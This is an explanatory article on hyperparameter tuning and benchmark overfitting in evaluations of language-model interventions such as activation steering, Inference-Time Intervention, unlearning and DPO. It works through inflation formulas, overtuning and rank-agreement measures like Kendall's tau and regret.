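# Testing whether a ranking of AI interventions survives beyond the benchmark they were tuned on

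## Interventions, their settings and the benchmarks they are tuned on

In language model research, an intervention is a procedure that changes a model's behavior after training. Researchers use interventions to make a model more truthful, make it less likely to flatter users, or remove dangerous knowledge. To compare interventions, they run each one on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and rank the scores. But every intervention has settings that researchers must choose first, such as how strongly it alters the model and where in the network it acts. They usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best, often on the same benchmark they later use for the ranking. They need separate evidence to show that such a ranking holds elsewhere.

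### Activations and the steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often thirty or more. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activations. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the total to predict the next token. Each layer includes attention heads, small units that fetch information from earlier tokens.

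Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can edit these numbers while it writes. Activation steering does so by adding a fixed vector. The simplest recipe, which Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, set out, starts from pairs of examples. Both members of a pair share a prompt, but one response shows the behaviour of interest and the other does not. The experimenter runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, and takes the mean difference:

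v = average over all pairs of (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ stands for the activations on the response with the behaviour and a⁻ for those on the response without it. When the model later answers a new question, the experimenter changes its activations h at the same layer:

h ← h + αv

α is the steering strength. If activations had only two entries, averaging (3, 1) on flattering answers and (1, 2) on plain ones, v would be (2, −1). A strength of 2 would then move a state of (1, 1) to (5, −1). A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour, and α = 0 has no effect.

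The formula doesn't specify the layer or the strength, so Hundia and colleagues swept 22 layers and five strengths, which makes 110 steered runs for every behaviour in every model. That count is the search budget, and the winning combination, which is then used on the test questions, is the operating point. The best layer often differs between behaviours and between models, so the sweep is repeated for each behaviour in each model. The gains vary widely. On questions about short-sighted choices, steering at the best layer raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT from 24% to 98%. On flattery, steering Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at its best layer gave 88%, against 86% without steering.

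### TruthfulQA and Inference-Time Intervention

Much of the literature on steering for truthfulness goes back to one method and one benchmark, TruthfulQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The questions invite popular misconceptions. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues tested their early questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more.

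An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score perfectly by replying "No comment" to everything. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether each answer was informative. Later work usually multiplies the two scores into a single truthful-and-informative figure. A multiple-choice version compares the probabilities that the model assigns to prewritten true and false answers. Lin and colleagues allowed no tuning of prompts or settings on TruthfulQA examples for their own baselines, but most people who have since used the benchmark to develop interventions have had to tune on its examples.

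Inference-Time Intervention, or ITI (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), is the best-known example. The model it first steered, LLaMA-7B, is long obsolete, but researchers still use the method as a baseline.

They took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labelled true or false, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head they fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from that head's output alone whether the answer is true. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out examples. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the top K. For each of these they computed the direction from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones, which is the mean difference again, computed for a single head. During generation they shifted each selected head's output along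 its direction at every token. The strength, α, is the size of this shift in standard deviations of the head's activations along that direction.

Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for particular values of K and α, so they chose them with a sweep. They used 5% of the questions for training and another 5% for validation, 81 questions in all, and averaged over five random draws. As the strength grew, the truthful-and-informative score rose and then fell, because a weak push changes little and a strong one drives the model towards "I have no comment", which is true but uninformative. They picked K = 48 and α = 15 "by considering multiple scores", including measures of how far the model's text had drifted from normal, so some judgement went into the choice. The location of the peak is also somewhat uncertain. In a separate search, which compared ways of computing the direction, the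 best strength for the same mean-difference direction was 20.

ITI raised scores on the benchmark it was tuned on. Using the same small share of the questions, it raised LLaMA-7B's truthful-and-informative score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Using more of the data, it raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues did not use the test questions to find the directions but, by their description, did use them to choose K and α. They also applied the same settings to three other datasets, where the gains were smaller.

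*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), a study of why models let false claims in a user's request pass, used ITI as a baseline on two newer models. It kept α = 15 and the same proportion of heads, 4.7% (6 heads in one model and 48 in the other), with probes trained on TruthfulQA. For its own steering method, the study tried seven strengths on each model and chose 10 for Qwen3.5-9B and 3 for the other. On Qwen3.5-9B, the new method corrected 56.7% of the false claims and ITI corrected 11.9%. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the methods themselves and how much to the fact that only the new method's strength was chosen for the task.

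Other researchers retune the intervention. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) selected ITI's strength separately for each model and dataset, from a grid of 0.5 to 3.0, and judged it by calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Two papers can therefore both report results for "ITI" at very different settings.

### How many settings one method has

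Experimenters tend to mention their choices of layer, strength and number of heads, but they make others too. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tried to list every choice in an ordinary steering pipeline. They count 14, although their catalogue has 15 rows.

| Stage | Settings in the catalogue of Deshpande and colleagues |
|---|---|
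| Building the example pairs | rule for pairing examples; number of pairs (128 in their case); base model |
| Computing the vector | extraction method; that method's own parameters; place in the layer where activations are read; token at which they are read |
| Steering | form of the edit (here h ← h + αv); place in the layer where it acts; one layer or all; which dimensions of the activations; strength; whether strength adapts to the example; which tokens; generation settings such as temperature and length |

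The papers varied only a few of these settings and fixed the others at conventional values, but the fixed settings can also have large effects. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) examined which text the activations come from and at which tokens, a choice that many papers mention only briefly. Taking the activations from the end of the prompt instead of averaging them over the answer raised steering success by 0.20 to 0.29 on the three models tested, even when layer and strength were chosen separately for each variant and success was measured on fresh questions.

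Settings also interact. When Deshpande and colleagues steered all layers at once, the best strength on one of their tasks was 0.7. When they steered a single layer, it was 9.0, with nearly the same final result, so a strength tuned for one arrangement does not carry over to the other. Their larger finding is that only a narrow range of settings works well. They used steered models to write training examples for safety classifiers, and only 41 of 136 steering configurations beat examples obtained by prompting alone. Researchers could therefore report that steering beats prompting or that it usually loses, depending on which configurations they tried.

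ITI ranks heads by probe accuracy, a sensible rule that cannot choose between heads with equal accuracy. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes an instruction-following task on which 650 heads classify the validation examples perfectly. ITI, which scored 0.0% on this task, can use only 48 of them, so its selection depends on how the software breaks ties.

### The best setting depends on the metric

A method's best settings can depend on which score is used, even within one benchmark. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that monitors the model's activations as it writes. When probes detect a drift towards falsehood, the method goes back ten tokens and rewrites them with steering switched on. In tests on TruthfulQA that varied the number of heads and the steering strength, the truthful-and-informative score peaked at 18 heads and a strength of 60. But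 the multiple-choice score MC2, the share of probability that the model places on the true answers, kept rising as both settings increased.

Strong steering makes written answers less informative, which lowers their truthful-and-informative score. The multiple-choice version has no such penalty because the model only weighs answers that are already written. An experimenter who tunes on the multiple-choice score MC2 will therefore end up with stronger steering than one who tunes on written answers, even though both use the same 817 questions.

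The order of methods can change too. Cheng and colleagues built two variants of their system, one taking its directions from trained probes and the other from simple averages. The averaging variant scores higher than the probe variant on written answers, 83.9% to 80.6%, but lower on MC2, 64.3% to 66.6%.

### Interventions other than steering

Like steering, other interventions have settings that someone must choose. Altered decoding changes how the model gets from its internal scores to the next token, without changing the activations. The method DoLa, for instance, contrasts the last layer's prediction with an earlier layer's, and its user must decide which early layers are eligible and where to cut off implausible tokens. Model editing rewrites selected weights, the stored numbers that training produced, so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. The editor has to choose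 which layers to rewrite and how strongly to enforce the change. Unlearning trains a model to lose some body of knowledge while keeping the rest. According to the tuning lists in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), its main settings are the learning rate (the size of each training step) and often the strength of a penalty for damage to everything else.

Unlearning also provides the clearest example of a ranking that depends on one setting, the learning rate. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the material to be forgotten. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmarking project, searched 27 combinations of settings for RMU, covering three learning rates, three strengths and three layers. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) shows what can happen without such a search. It compared RMU with another method, KL Min, on a model that handles both images and text, using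 the same training configuration for both. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to have no effect, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. Using identical settings did not make the comparison fair, because the choice of learning rate determined which method won.

### Item overfitting and benchmark overfitting

It is fairer to tune each method separately and compare them at their best settings. If method A then beats method B on one benchmark, what can we conclude about how they compare elsewhere?

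Sometimes little of an intervention's lead on one benchmark carries over to others. Cheng and colleagues compared ITI with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a mean-difference vector to the residual stream. On TruthfulQA's written answers, ITI scored 76.1% and CAA 60.0%. Across six other multiple-choice datasets, CAA averaged 66.8% and ITI 65.8%. This is fairly good evidence that a sixteen-point lead on TruthfulQA may not hold on other datasets. It is poor evidence that CAA is the better method in general, because its average lead was only one point and ITI scored slightly higher on two of the six.

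An intervention's lead on the benchmark it was tuned on can fail to hold elsewhere for two reasons. The first is item overfitting, in which the winning setting suits the particular questions in the sample and loses its advantage on new questions of the same kind. This is more likely with small tuning sets. Five per cent of TruthfulQA is about 41 questions, so a single answer moves the validation score by more than two percentage points, and a couple of lucky answers can decide which setting wins. Averaging over several random draws, as Li and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

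Benchmark overfitting occurs when the winning setting suits a feature of the whole benchmark, such as its format, topic, metric or balance of answers. Fresh questions from the same benchmark share that feature, so the advantage remains on them and disappears only on a different test of the same behaviour.

TruthfulQA has many such features. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version that offers one true and one false answer, of similar form where possible. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers in the new version, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It still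 picked out the true answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer to questions about popular myths. A steering strength that makes a model more likely to answer no to any question would raise its score on TruthfulQA, including on held-out questions, but lower its score on a quiz whose correct answers are mostly yes. Li and colleagues' results don't show that ITI's gain came about this way, but a TruthfulQA score alone could not rule it out.

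Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, give direct evidence that the effect of steering can depend on answer format. They built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether some conduct is taboo, normal or expected, with those labels always at A, B and C in that order. On held-out questions with the same lettering, steering moved the model's preference towards the intended label by 4.63 units of log-likelihood. They then kept the vector and every setting fixed but reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering still moved the model's preference towards the old letter by 3.00 units, but moved it 0.33 units away from the intended meaning.

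On one dataset of everyday moral judgements, however, the effect followed the answer's meaning more than its letter. Where the effect did follow the letter more, it did so mainly in the later layers. This matters when choosing a layer by sweep, because the letter and the meaning coincide under the original lettering, so a layer that promotes the letter C gets the same score as one that promotes the meaning "expected".

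## How searching for the best setting inflates a score

Item overfitting is easier to quantify than benchmark overfitting because it comes from chance. An experimenter who knows the number of questions and the number of settings tried can roughly estimate how much of a winning score is due to luck.

### The best of many noisy scores

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, write a measured accuracy as a sum. One part is the accuracy the method would reach over all the questions that could have been in the test. The other is an error that depends on which questions ended up in it. For setting number i:

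mᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ

Here m is the measured score, q the true quality and e the sampling error. If the experimenter fixes a setting in advance, e averages zero over repeated samples of questions. If the experimenter instead tries T settings and reports the highest score, the winner's e is positive on average, because a setting can score highest through a high q, a high e or both.

The effect is easiest to see when all T settings are equally good, because then their scores differ only because of error. Suppose the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ (the standard error of the score). The winner's score then exceeds its true quality by c(T)·σ on average, where c(T) is the expected value of the largest of T random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

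In practice the errors are not independent, because every setting answers the same questions. If the sample contains unusually many hard questions, all the scores fall together, and an error common to all settings cannot help one of them win. We can split each error into a common part g and a private part zᵢ, both standard normal draws:

eᵢ = σ · (√ρ · g + √(1−ρ) · zᵢ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two settings. Since g is the same for every setting, it has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the private part contributes to the winner's excess:

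expected inflation ≈ c(T) · σ · √(1−ρ)

If ρ is 1, the settings get exactly the same questions right and there is no luck to select.

When the settings differ in true quality, the formula gives an upper bound on the inflation, because the winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among the T settings. A setting that is far better than the rest wins whichever sample is drawn, so its score is hardly inflated. The formula is also approximate because it assumes the same ρ for every pair of settings. In a real sweep, steering strengths of 2 and 2.5 may give nearly identical answers, while strengths of 2 and 10 do not.

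### A worked example

Take a benchmark of 400 questions and a method that answers 60% of them correctly. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.45 percentage points. The formula then gives these inflations, in points:

| Settings tried (T) | c(T) | Independent errors | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
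| 27 | 2.00 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 110 | 2.54 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.9 | 3.6 |

A correlation of 0.8 means that if two settings are both 60% accurate, one is right and the other wrong on about 38 of the 400 questions.

Suppose that two steering methods both have a true accuracy of 60% at every setting. One always acts at the same layer, so the experimenter tries only five strengths. The other can act at any of 22 layers, which makes 110 combinations of layer and strength, as in the sweep by Hundia and colleagues. With ρ at 0.8, the experimenter reports on average 61.3% for the first method and 62.8% for the second. The second method leads by 1.5 points even though it is no better. If the errors were independent, it would lead by 3.4 points.

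Inflation rises slowly with the number of settings. Going from 5 settings to 110 roughly doubles it, and going from 110 to 1,000 adds less than a point when ρ is 0.8. The number of questions matters more. With 40 questions instead of 400, every entry in the table grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so at the same ρ the inflation is 4.0 points for 5 settings and 8.8 for 110. Each of ITI's validation splits has about 40 questions.

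A small sample also makes a worse setting more likely to win. Suppose one setting's true accuracy is 62% and another's is 60%. With ρ at 0.8, the worse setting scores higher about one time in ten on 400 shared questions, and about one time in three on 40.

### What reorders a ranking and what does not

Inflated scores can change a ranking only when some methods are inflated more than others. Method A's measured lead over method B is its true lead, plus A's inflation minus B's, plus noise. If both scores are three points too high, the errors cancel. In an experiment with 36,000 trained models, Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning only one side of each comparison on the test questions changed the rank of 18 of 40 models, while tuning every model on them changed the rank of only 2.

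When two methods have unequal tuning budgets, their inflation does not cancel, as the worked example shows. The extreme case is a baseline that nobody tuned. Its T is 1 and its inflation is zero, so all of the tuned method's inflation counts towards the lead. *Knowing but Not Correcting* tried seven strengths and reports a 45-point lead over ITI at its original strength. On 400 questions with ρ at 0.8, picking the best of seven equally good strengths inflates the score by about 1.5 points, so luck in the search can't explain that lead. But the formula leaves out another handicap of an untuned baseline, since its default setting may be truly bad for the new task.

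Even with equal search budgets, one method's score can be inflated more than another's, because methods differ in how much their settings affect their answers. Suppose an experimenter tries 27 settings for each of two methods on 400 questions. If changing the settings of the first method barely changes its answers, ρ might be 0.95, and its inflation would be 1.1 points. If changing the settings of the second method changes many answers, ρ might be 0.5, and its inflation would be 3.5 points, which gives it a 2.4-point advantage from the search alone.

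The standard machine learning reference for this argument is Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), which compares two versions of a classifier that labels a new example by its similarity to known ones. In the plain version, a single setting controls how fast similarity falls with distance. The flexible version has a separate setting for each input feature. Its best possible result is at least as good as the plain version's, because it can copy the plain version by making all these settings equal.

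The flexible version usually did worse on test data. Across 13 datasets, it had the better selection score (the score used for choosing settings) on 11, but the higher test error on 10. On the heart dataset, with 170 training examples and 13 features, its selection score improved from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better), while its test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. The extra settings gave the search more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

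Cawley and Talbot also checked whether inflation cancels out when every method goes through the same flawed procedure. They examined a popular shortcut in which researchers chose settings on the first five of 100 random splits of the data and used the median values for all 100. This lets some test examples influence the choice and hides how much the settings chosen on a single split can vary. On the heart dataset, the shortcut lowered the measured error of the similarity-based classifier by 1.0 point and that of a rival Gaussian process classifier by 0.3. It favoured the similarity-based classifier by a statistically significant margin on 5 of the 13 datasets and did not significantly favour the rival on any.

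This seems to conflict with the stable rankings that Fregonara and colleagues found, but the set-ups differ. They compared related neural networks on each task, searched the same kinds of settings for all of them and gave each 30 random tries. Cawley and Talbot compared classifiers that chose their settings in different ways. Comparisons of interventions tend to be more like Cawley and Talbot's, since steering, altered decoding and fine-tuning differ in which settings they have and how many. So it would be unwise to assume that the inflation cancels out when comparing them.

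### Overtuning: when the search ends on a worse setting

Besides producing a misleading score, a long search can leave the experimenter with a worse setting than one they already had. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning and define it precisely in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*.

An experimenter tries a series of settings and keeps the one with the lowest validation error so far, called the current favourite. Each new favourite beats the previous one on the validation data but may do worse on new data. Overtuning is the current favourite's test error minus the lowest test error among all favourites so far. To compare across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide this by the largest improvement that any favourite achieved over the starting setting.

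Suppose the first setting has a test error of 30%, a setting preferred later in the search has 20%, and the search ends on a setting with 22%. Overtuning is the 2-point increase from 20% to 22%. Relative overtuning divides that by the earlier 10-point improvement, which gives 0.2. A value of 1 means the final setting is no better than the first, and a value above 1 means it is worse.

Inflation alone does not cause overtuning. In one of their examples, two settings have validation errors of 0.30 and 0.20 and test errors of 0.40 and 0.35. Both validation errors are too optimistic, but the setting with the lower validation error also has the lower test error. If the gap between validation and test error is the same for every setting, overtuning is impossible, for the same reason that equal inflation can't change the ranking of methods.

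Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the records of seven published tuning studies to see how often this happens. Most of the data are tables, from which models predict a category or a number. Among the collections, TabZilla covers 176 classification datasets, TabRepo contributed 175 datasets of several kinds, and PD1 contributed 18 deep learning tasks. The smallest search covered about 29 settings and the largest 62,208.

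About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and in about 70% the search lost less than a tenth of its gain. In about 10%, the chosen setting did worse on test data than the default or the first setting tried. These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by a gain near zero gives meaningless values. The omitted runs include every run in which no setting the search later favoured beat the starting setting on test data, so the share of all runs in which tuning made test performance worse could be higher or lower than 10%.

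Overtuning also varied widely between studies. In TabRepo and in Nagler and colleagues' study of ten classification tasks, more than half of the runs showed overtuning and more than 15% ended worse than they began. FCNet, a study of small neural networks on four datasets, had the longest searches but almost no overtuning, so a large search budget alone is not enough to cause overtuning.

Schneider and colleagues used 14,400 runs from the study by Nagler and colleagues to look for the causes of overtuning. Each run tried 500 random settings. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off, which fits the slow growth of c(T). Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning, and scoring each setting on many different splits of the data instead of one cut the odds by almost 40%. The type of model mattered most. The odds were about five times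 higher for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, than for a simple linear model.

None of these runs involved steering or any other intervention on a language model, so the 10% figure does not carry over directly, though its causes probably do. In the smallest datasets in the study by Nagler and colleagues, a single split left 100 examples for comparing settings, and experimenters sometimes choose steering strengths using fewer than that. However, steering sweeps often cover fewer than 500 settings.

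Overtuning is not a reason to stop tuning. Schneider and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who tries one setting and gets a test error of 0.35. Another tries ten settings and chooses one with a test error of 0.22, passing over one with 0.20. Only the second experimenter has overtuned, but their result is still clearly better.

### The range of the search can decide the winner

Besides luck in the sample of questions, a ranking can depend on which settings the experimenter tries, and adding more questions does not remove that dependence. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) showed this by reaching opposite conclusions about the same methods from two reasonable-looking searches.

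Cooper and colleagues' main example concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. An influential paper by Wilson and colleagues had reported that simple optimisers beat Adam, an "adaptive" optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Cooper and colleagues repeated one of its experiments, training the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They searched over learning rates but left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and the simple optimisers won again.

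Cooper and colleagues then searched over one more of Adam's settings, a constant called ε. Adam divides each step by a number that includes ε, and users normally keep ε tiny because it is there to keep the division stable. When they allowed very large values, Adam performed about as well as the simple optimisers. They had expected this, because with a large enough ε Adam behaves almost exactly like Heavy Ball, one of the simple optimisers.

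Adam arguably caught up only by turning into its rival, which supports the broader argument. The general claim that simple optimisers beat Adam was false, but the narrower claim that they beat Adam with a small ε might have held up. Cooper and colleagues similarly observe that narrower claims could help to avoid such contradictions.

Their other example uses no unusual values. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text with two optimisers, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, and ran each optimiser ten times with each of two grids of learning rates. Nesterov did better when the grid was 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball did better when it was 10, 20, 30 and 40. The shorter grid is the longer one with five values removed, and few readers would question either in a paper.

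Statistical tests do little to guard against this inflation. The error bars in the VGG16 experiment came from five repeated runs of each configuration, so they show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the same search, but not how it would change with a different search.

The same problem can arise with steering strength. In the earlier example, Deshpande and colleagues needed a strength of 0.7 for all layers but 9.0 for a single layer. An experimenter who tried strengths only up to 3 would have missed the best value for the single layer and could have reported a clear winner when there was none.

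Cooper and colleagues recommend widening the search range until performance starts to fall at its edge, and stating how the range was chosen. They also propose drawing a conclusion only if it survives many random searches. To test this, they ran 200 random trials for each optimiser, then drew small samples from the results 10,000 times. Plain gradient descent beat Adam in about 21% of the draws and did not in about 79%. A researcher who required 75% agreement would conclude that it does not beat Adam, and one who required 80% would conclude nothing. They prove that a stricter version, which requires unanimity, can't lead to contradictory conclusions within a given computing budget. The proof assumes a limit on how much the permitted search ranges can differ, and it guarantees only that the conclusions are consistent, not that they are correct.

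### Why the formula covers item overfitting only

The inflation formula depends on σ, which describes how much a score would change with a new random sample of questions from the same source. Retesting the winning setting on new questions reveals the inflation, because the luck that raised its score does not carry over. This stops working if researchers reuse the new questions so often that they become a tuning set. Tuning on more questions reduces the inflation. With 40,000 questions instead of 400, the best of 110 settings at a correlation of 0.8 gains about 0.3 points from luck, down from 2.8.

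Benchmark overfitting does not shrink in this way. To include it, the measured score needs a third term:

mᵢ = qᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here q is how well setting i produces the behaviour in general, and b is the advantage it gets from features of this benchmark. On TruthfulQA, for instance, a steering strength that makes the model more likely to say no would have a positive b. Testing on fresh questions from the same benchmark would not change b.

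A search selects for b just as it selects for e. Suppose that 110 settings are equally good in general, but their benchmark-specific advantages vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of these advantages will be about 5 points on average, whether the benchmark has 400 questions or 400,000. In a real comparison, nobody knows that standard deviation, and unlike σ, it can't be calculated from the number of questions. Estimating it requires a different test of the same behaviour that doesn't share the benchmark's peculiarities.

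## Measuring whether a ranking has survived

Suppose an experimenter tunes several interventions on one benchmark, ranks them, and then ranks them again on a second test without changing their settings. The two rankings will rarely match exactly. To decide whether the first one survived, the experimenter needs to measure how far the two differ and estimate how far they would differ by chance.

### Four measures of agreement

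Kendall's τ counts pairs of methods. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and a pair counts as reversed when the method that scored higher on the first test scores lower on the second. If there are no ties,

τ = 1 − 2 × (reversed pairs ÷ all pairs)

τ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and it averages 0 for unrelated ones. When two neighbours among eight methods swap places, they reverse one pair, so τ = 1 − 2/28 = 0.929.

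Spearman's ρ depends on how many places each method moves. If d is that number for each of n methods,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Because of the squaring, one long move lowers ρ more than several short ones. For eight methods, the two measures work out as follows:

| Change in the order | Reversed pairs | τ | ρ | Winner stays first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th and 8th swap | 1 | 0.929 | 0.976 | yes |
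| 1st and 2nd swap | 1 | 0.929 | 0.976 | no |
| All four neighbouring pairs swap | 4 | 0.714 | 0.905 | no |
| 2nd falls to 6th | 4 | 0.714 | 0.762 | yes |
| 1st falls to 8th | 7 | 0.500 | 0.333 | no |

A swap at the top lowers τ and ρ exactly as much as a swap at the bottom. In the last row, the former winner is now the worst method available, yet both measures are still positive, because the other seven methods kept their order. Someone who wants to pick a method therefore needs two further measures. One is simply whether the winner stays first. The other is regret, the score lost by keeping the old winner:

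regret = best score on the new test − old winner's score on the new test

If the old winner scores 64% on the new test and the best method scores 70%, the regret is 6 points. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst methods gives normalised regret, which is 0 if the old winner is still the best and 1 if it is now the worst. This makes tests with different scales comparable, but it can exaggerate small differences. If all eight methods score between 69% and 70% and the old winner comes last, its normalised regret is 1, although it scores at most one point below the best.

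All these measures are crude when there are few methods. With three methods, a single swap between neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.33. Perfect agreement is also weak evidence, since a random order has a one in six chance of matching the original with three methods and a one in 24 chance with four.

### Telling a real change from noise

Two methods can swap places through noise alone if their scores are close. The usual check is a paired bootstrap. If methods A and B have both answered the same 400 questions, the bootstrap draws 400 from that set at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both methods' answers to each question together, recomputes A's lead, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these leads form a 95% confidence interval for A's lead.

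If A alone is right on 24 of the questions, B alone is right on 14, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest, then A leads by 10 questions, or 2.5 points. The paired interval runs from about −0.5 to 5.5 points, so B could still be the better method. If both methods are about 60% accurate and the experimenter ignores the pairing, the interval is more than twice as wide, from about −4.3 to 9.3 points. Pairing helps because a hard question usually lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. The same procedure gives an interval for τ when the experimenter resamples the questions for all the methods at once and ranks the methods again each time.

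Resampling questions only shows how much the result depends on which questions were in the test. The result would also vary if the experimenter repeated the search on another tuning set or built the steering vector from other example pairs. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that covers this variation, which Fregonara and colleagues adopt in their experiment on test-set tuning. The experimenter repeats the whole procedure many times, varying every source of randomness they can control, and estimates the probability that A outperforms B as the share of runs in which A scores higher, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that A and B are equally likely to score higher.

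For a steering method, one such run would require drawing new example pairs and a new tuning set, sweeping the settings again and testing the best one. This takes a lot of compute. Fregonara and colleagues used 30 runs, the minimum that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend, and their intervals for this kind of probability were still around 0.10 to 0.17 wide.

### Positive rank agreement with high regret

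*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case in which rank agreement and regret lead to different conclusions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Its two main settings are the learning rate and β, which controls the trade-off between fitting the preferences and staying close to the starting model. Mahadik and colleagues trained five sizes of the Qwen3 model with the same nine combinations of these settings and scored the resulting models on eleven benchmarks. They ranked settings rather than methods, but the measures work the same way.

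On the average of all eleven benchmarks, the rankings for the 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models agreed weakly (ρ = 0.23), but the 4-billion model's best setting had a normalised regret of 0.784 on the 14-billion model, much closer to the worst of the nine settings than to the best. Conversely, the rankings for the 0.6-billion and 8-billion models were negatively correlated, yet the smaller model's best setting had a regret of only 0.287 on the larger one.

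Unlike τ and ρ, regret also depends on the direction of transfer. Using the 14-billion-parameter model's best setting on the 4-billion-parameter model gave a regret of 0.251, about a third of the regret in the other direction.

With only nine settings, a ρ of 0.23 is hard to distinguish from zero. Mahadik and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be noise. Their results show that the measures can disagree in practice, but not how often they do.

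Four of the benchmarks Mahadik and colleagues used rely on a second language model to judge chat responses. When two different judges scored the same responses, their rankings of the nine settings correlated at 0.90 or more for the four larger models. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the correlation was −0.27, possibly because its responses were too similar for the judges to tell apart. If two judges rank the same options differently, an experimenter shouldn't expect either ranking to reappear on another benchmark.

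### An experiment with 36,000 trained models

Fregonara and colleagues ran the largest direct test of whether tuning on the test questions changes a ranking. They compared eight network architectures on each of five classification datasets. Two were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, which consists of short signals based on handwritten digits. The other three were language tasks that involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

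Each run for an architecture had four steps:

1. Draw a random split of the data into training, validation and test examples.
2. Choose 30 combinations of settings at random, including the learning rate and the random seed for the starting weights.
3. Train a model with each combination and record its validation accuracy and test accuracy.
4. Pick one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy.

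Fregonara and colleagues measured inflation as the test accuracy of the model chosen on the test set minus that of the model chosen on the validation set. Both models come from the same run of 30, so any difference between their test scores is due to how they were chosen. The study had 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each of five datasets, or 36,000 models in total.

They then ranked the architectures in two ways. In the unfair comparison, they tuned one model on the test data and its rivals on the validation data. In the fair comparison, they tuned every model on the test data. The last two columns show how many models overtook a rival in mean accuracy over the 30 runs.

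| Dataset | Test examples | Inflation across the eight models (points) | Overtook a rival, one model tuned on test | Overtook a rival, all tuned on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 | 1 |

Inflation was smallest on the dataset with the most test examples and largest on the one with the fewest, which is consistent with the inflation formula. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across runs. On the two image benchmarks, it was about half that standard deviation. The highest ratio of inflation to standard deviation was 1.25, for DistilBERT on RTE.

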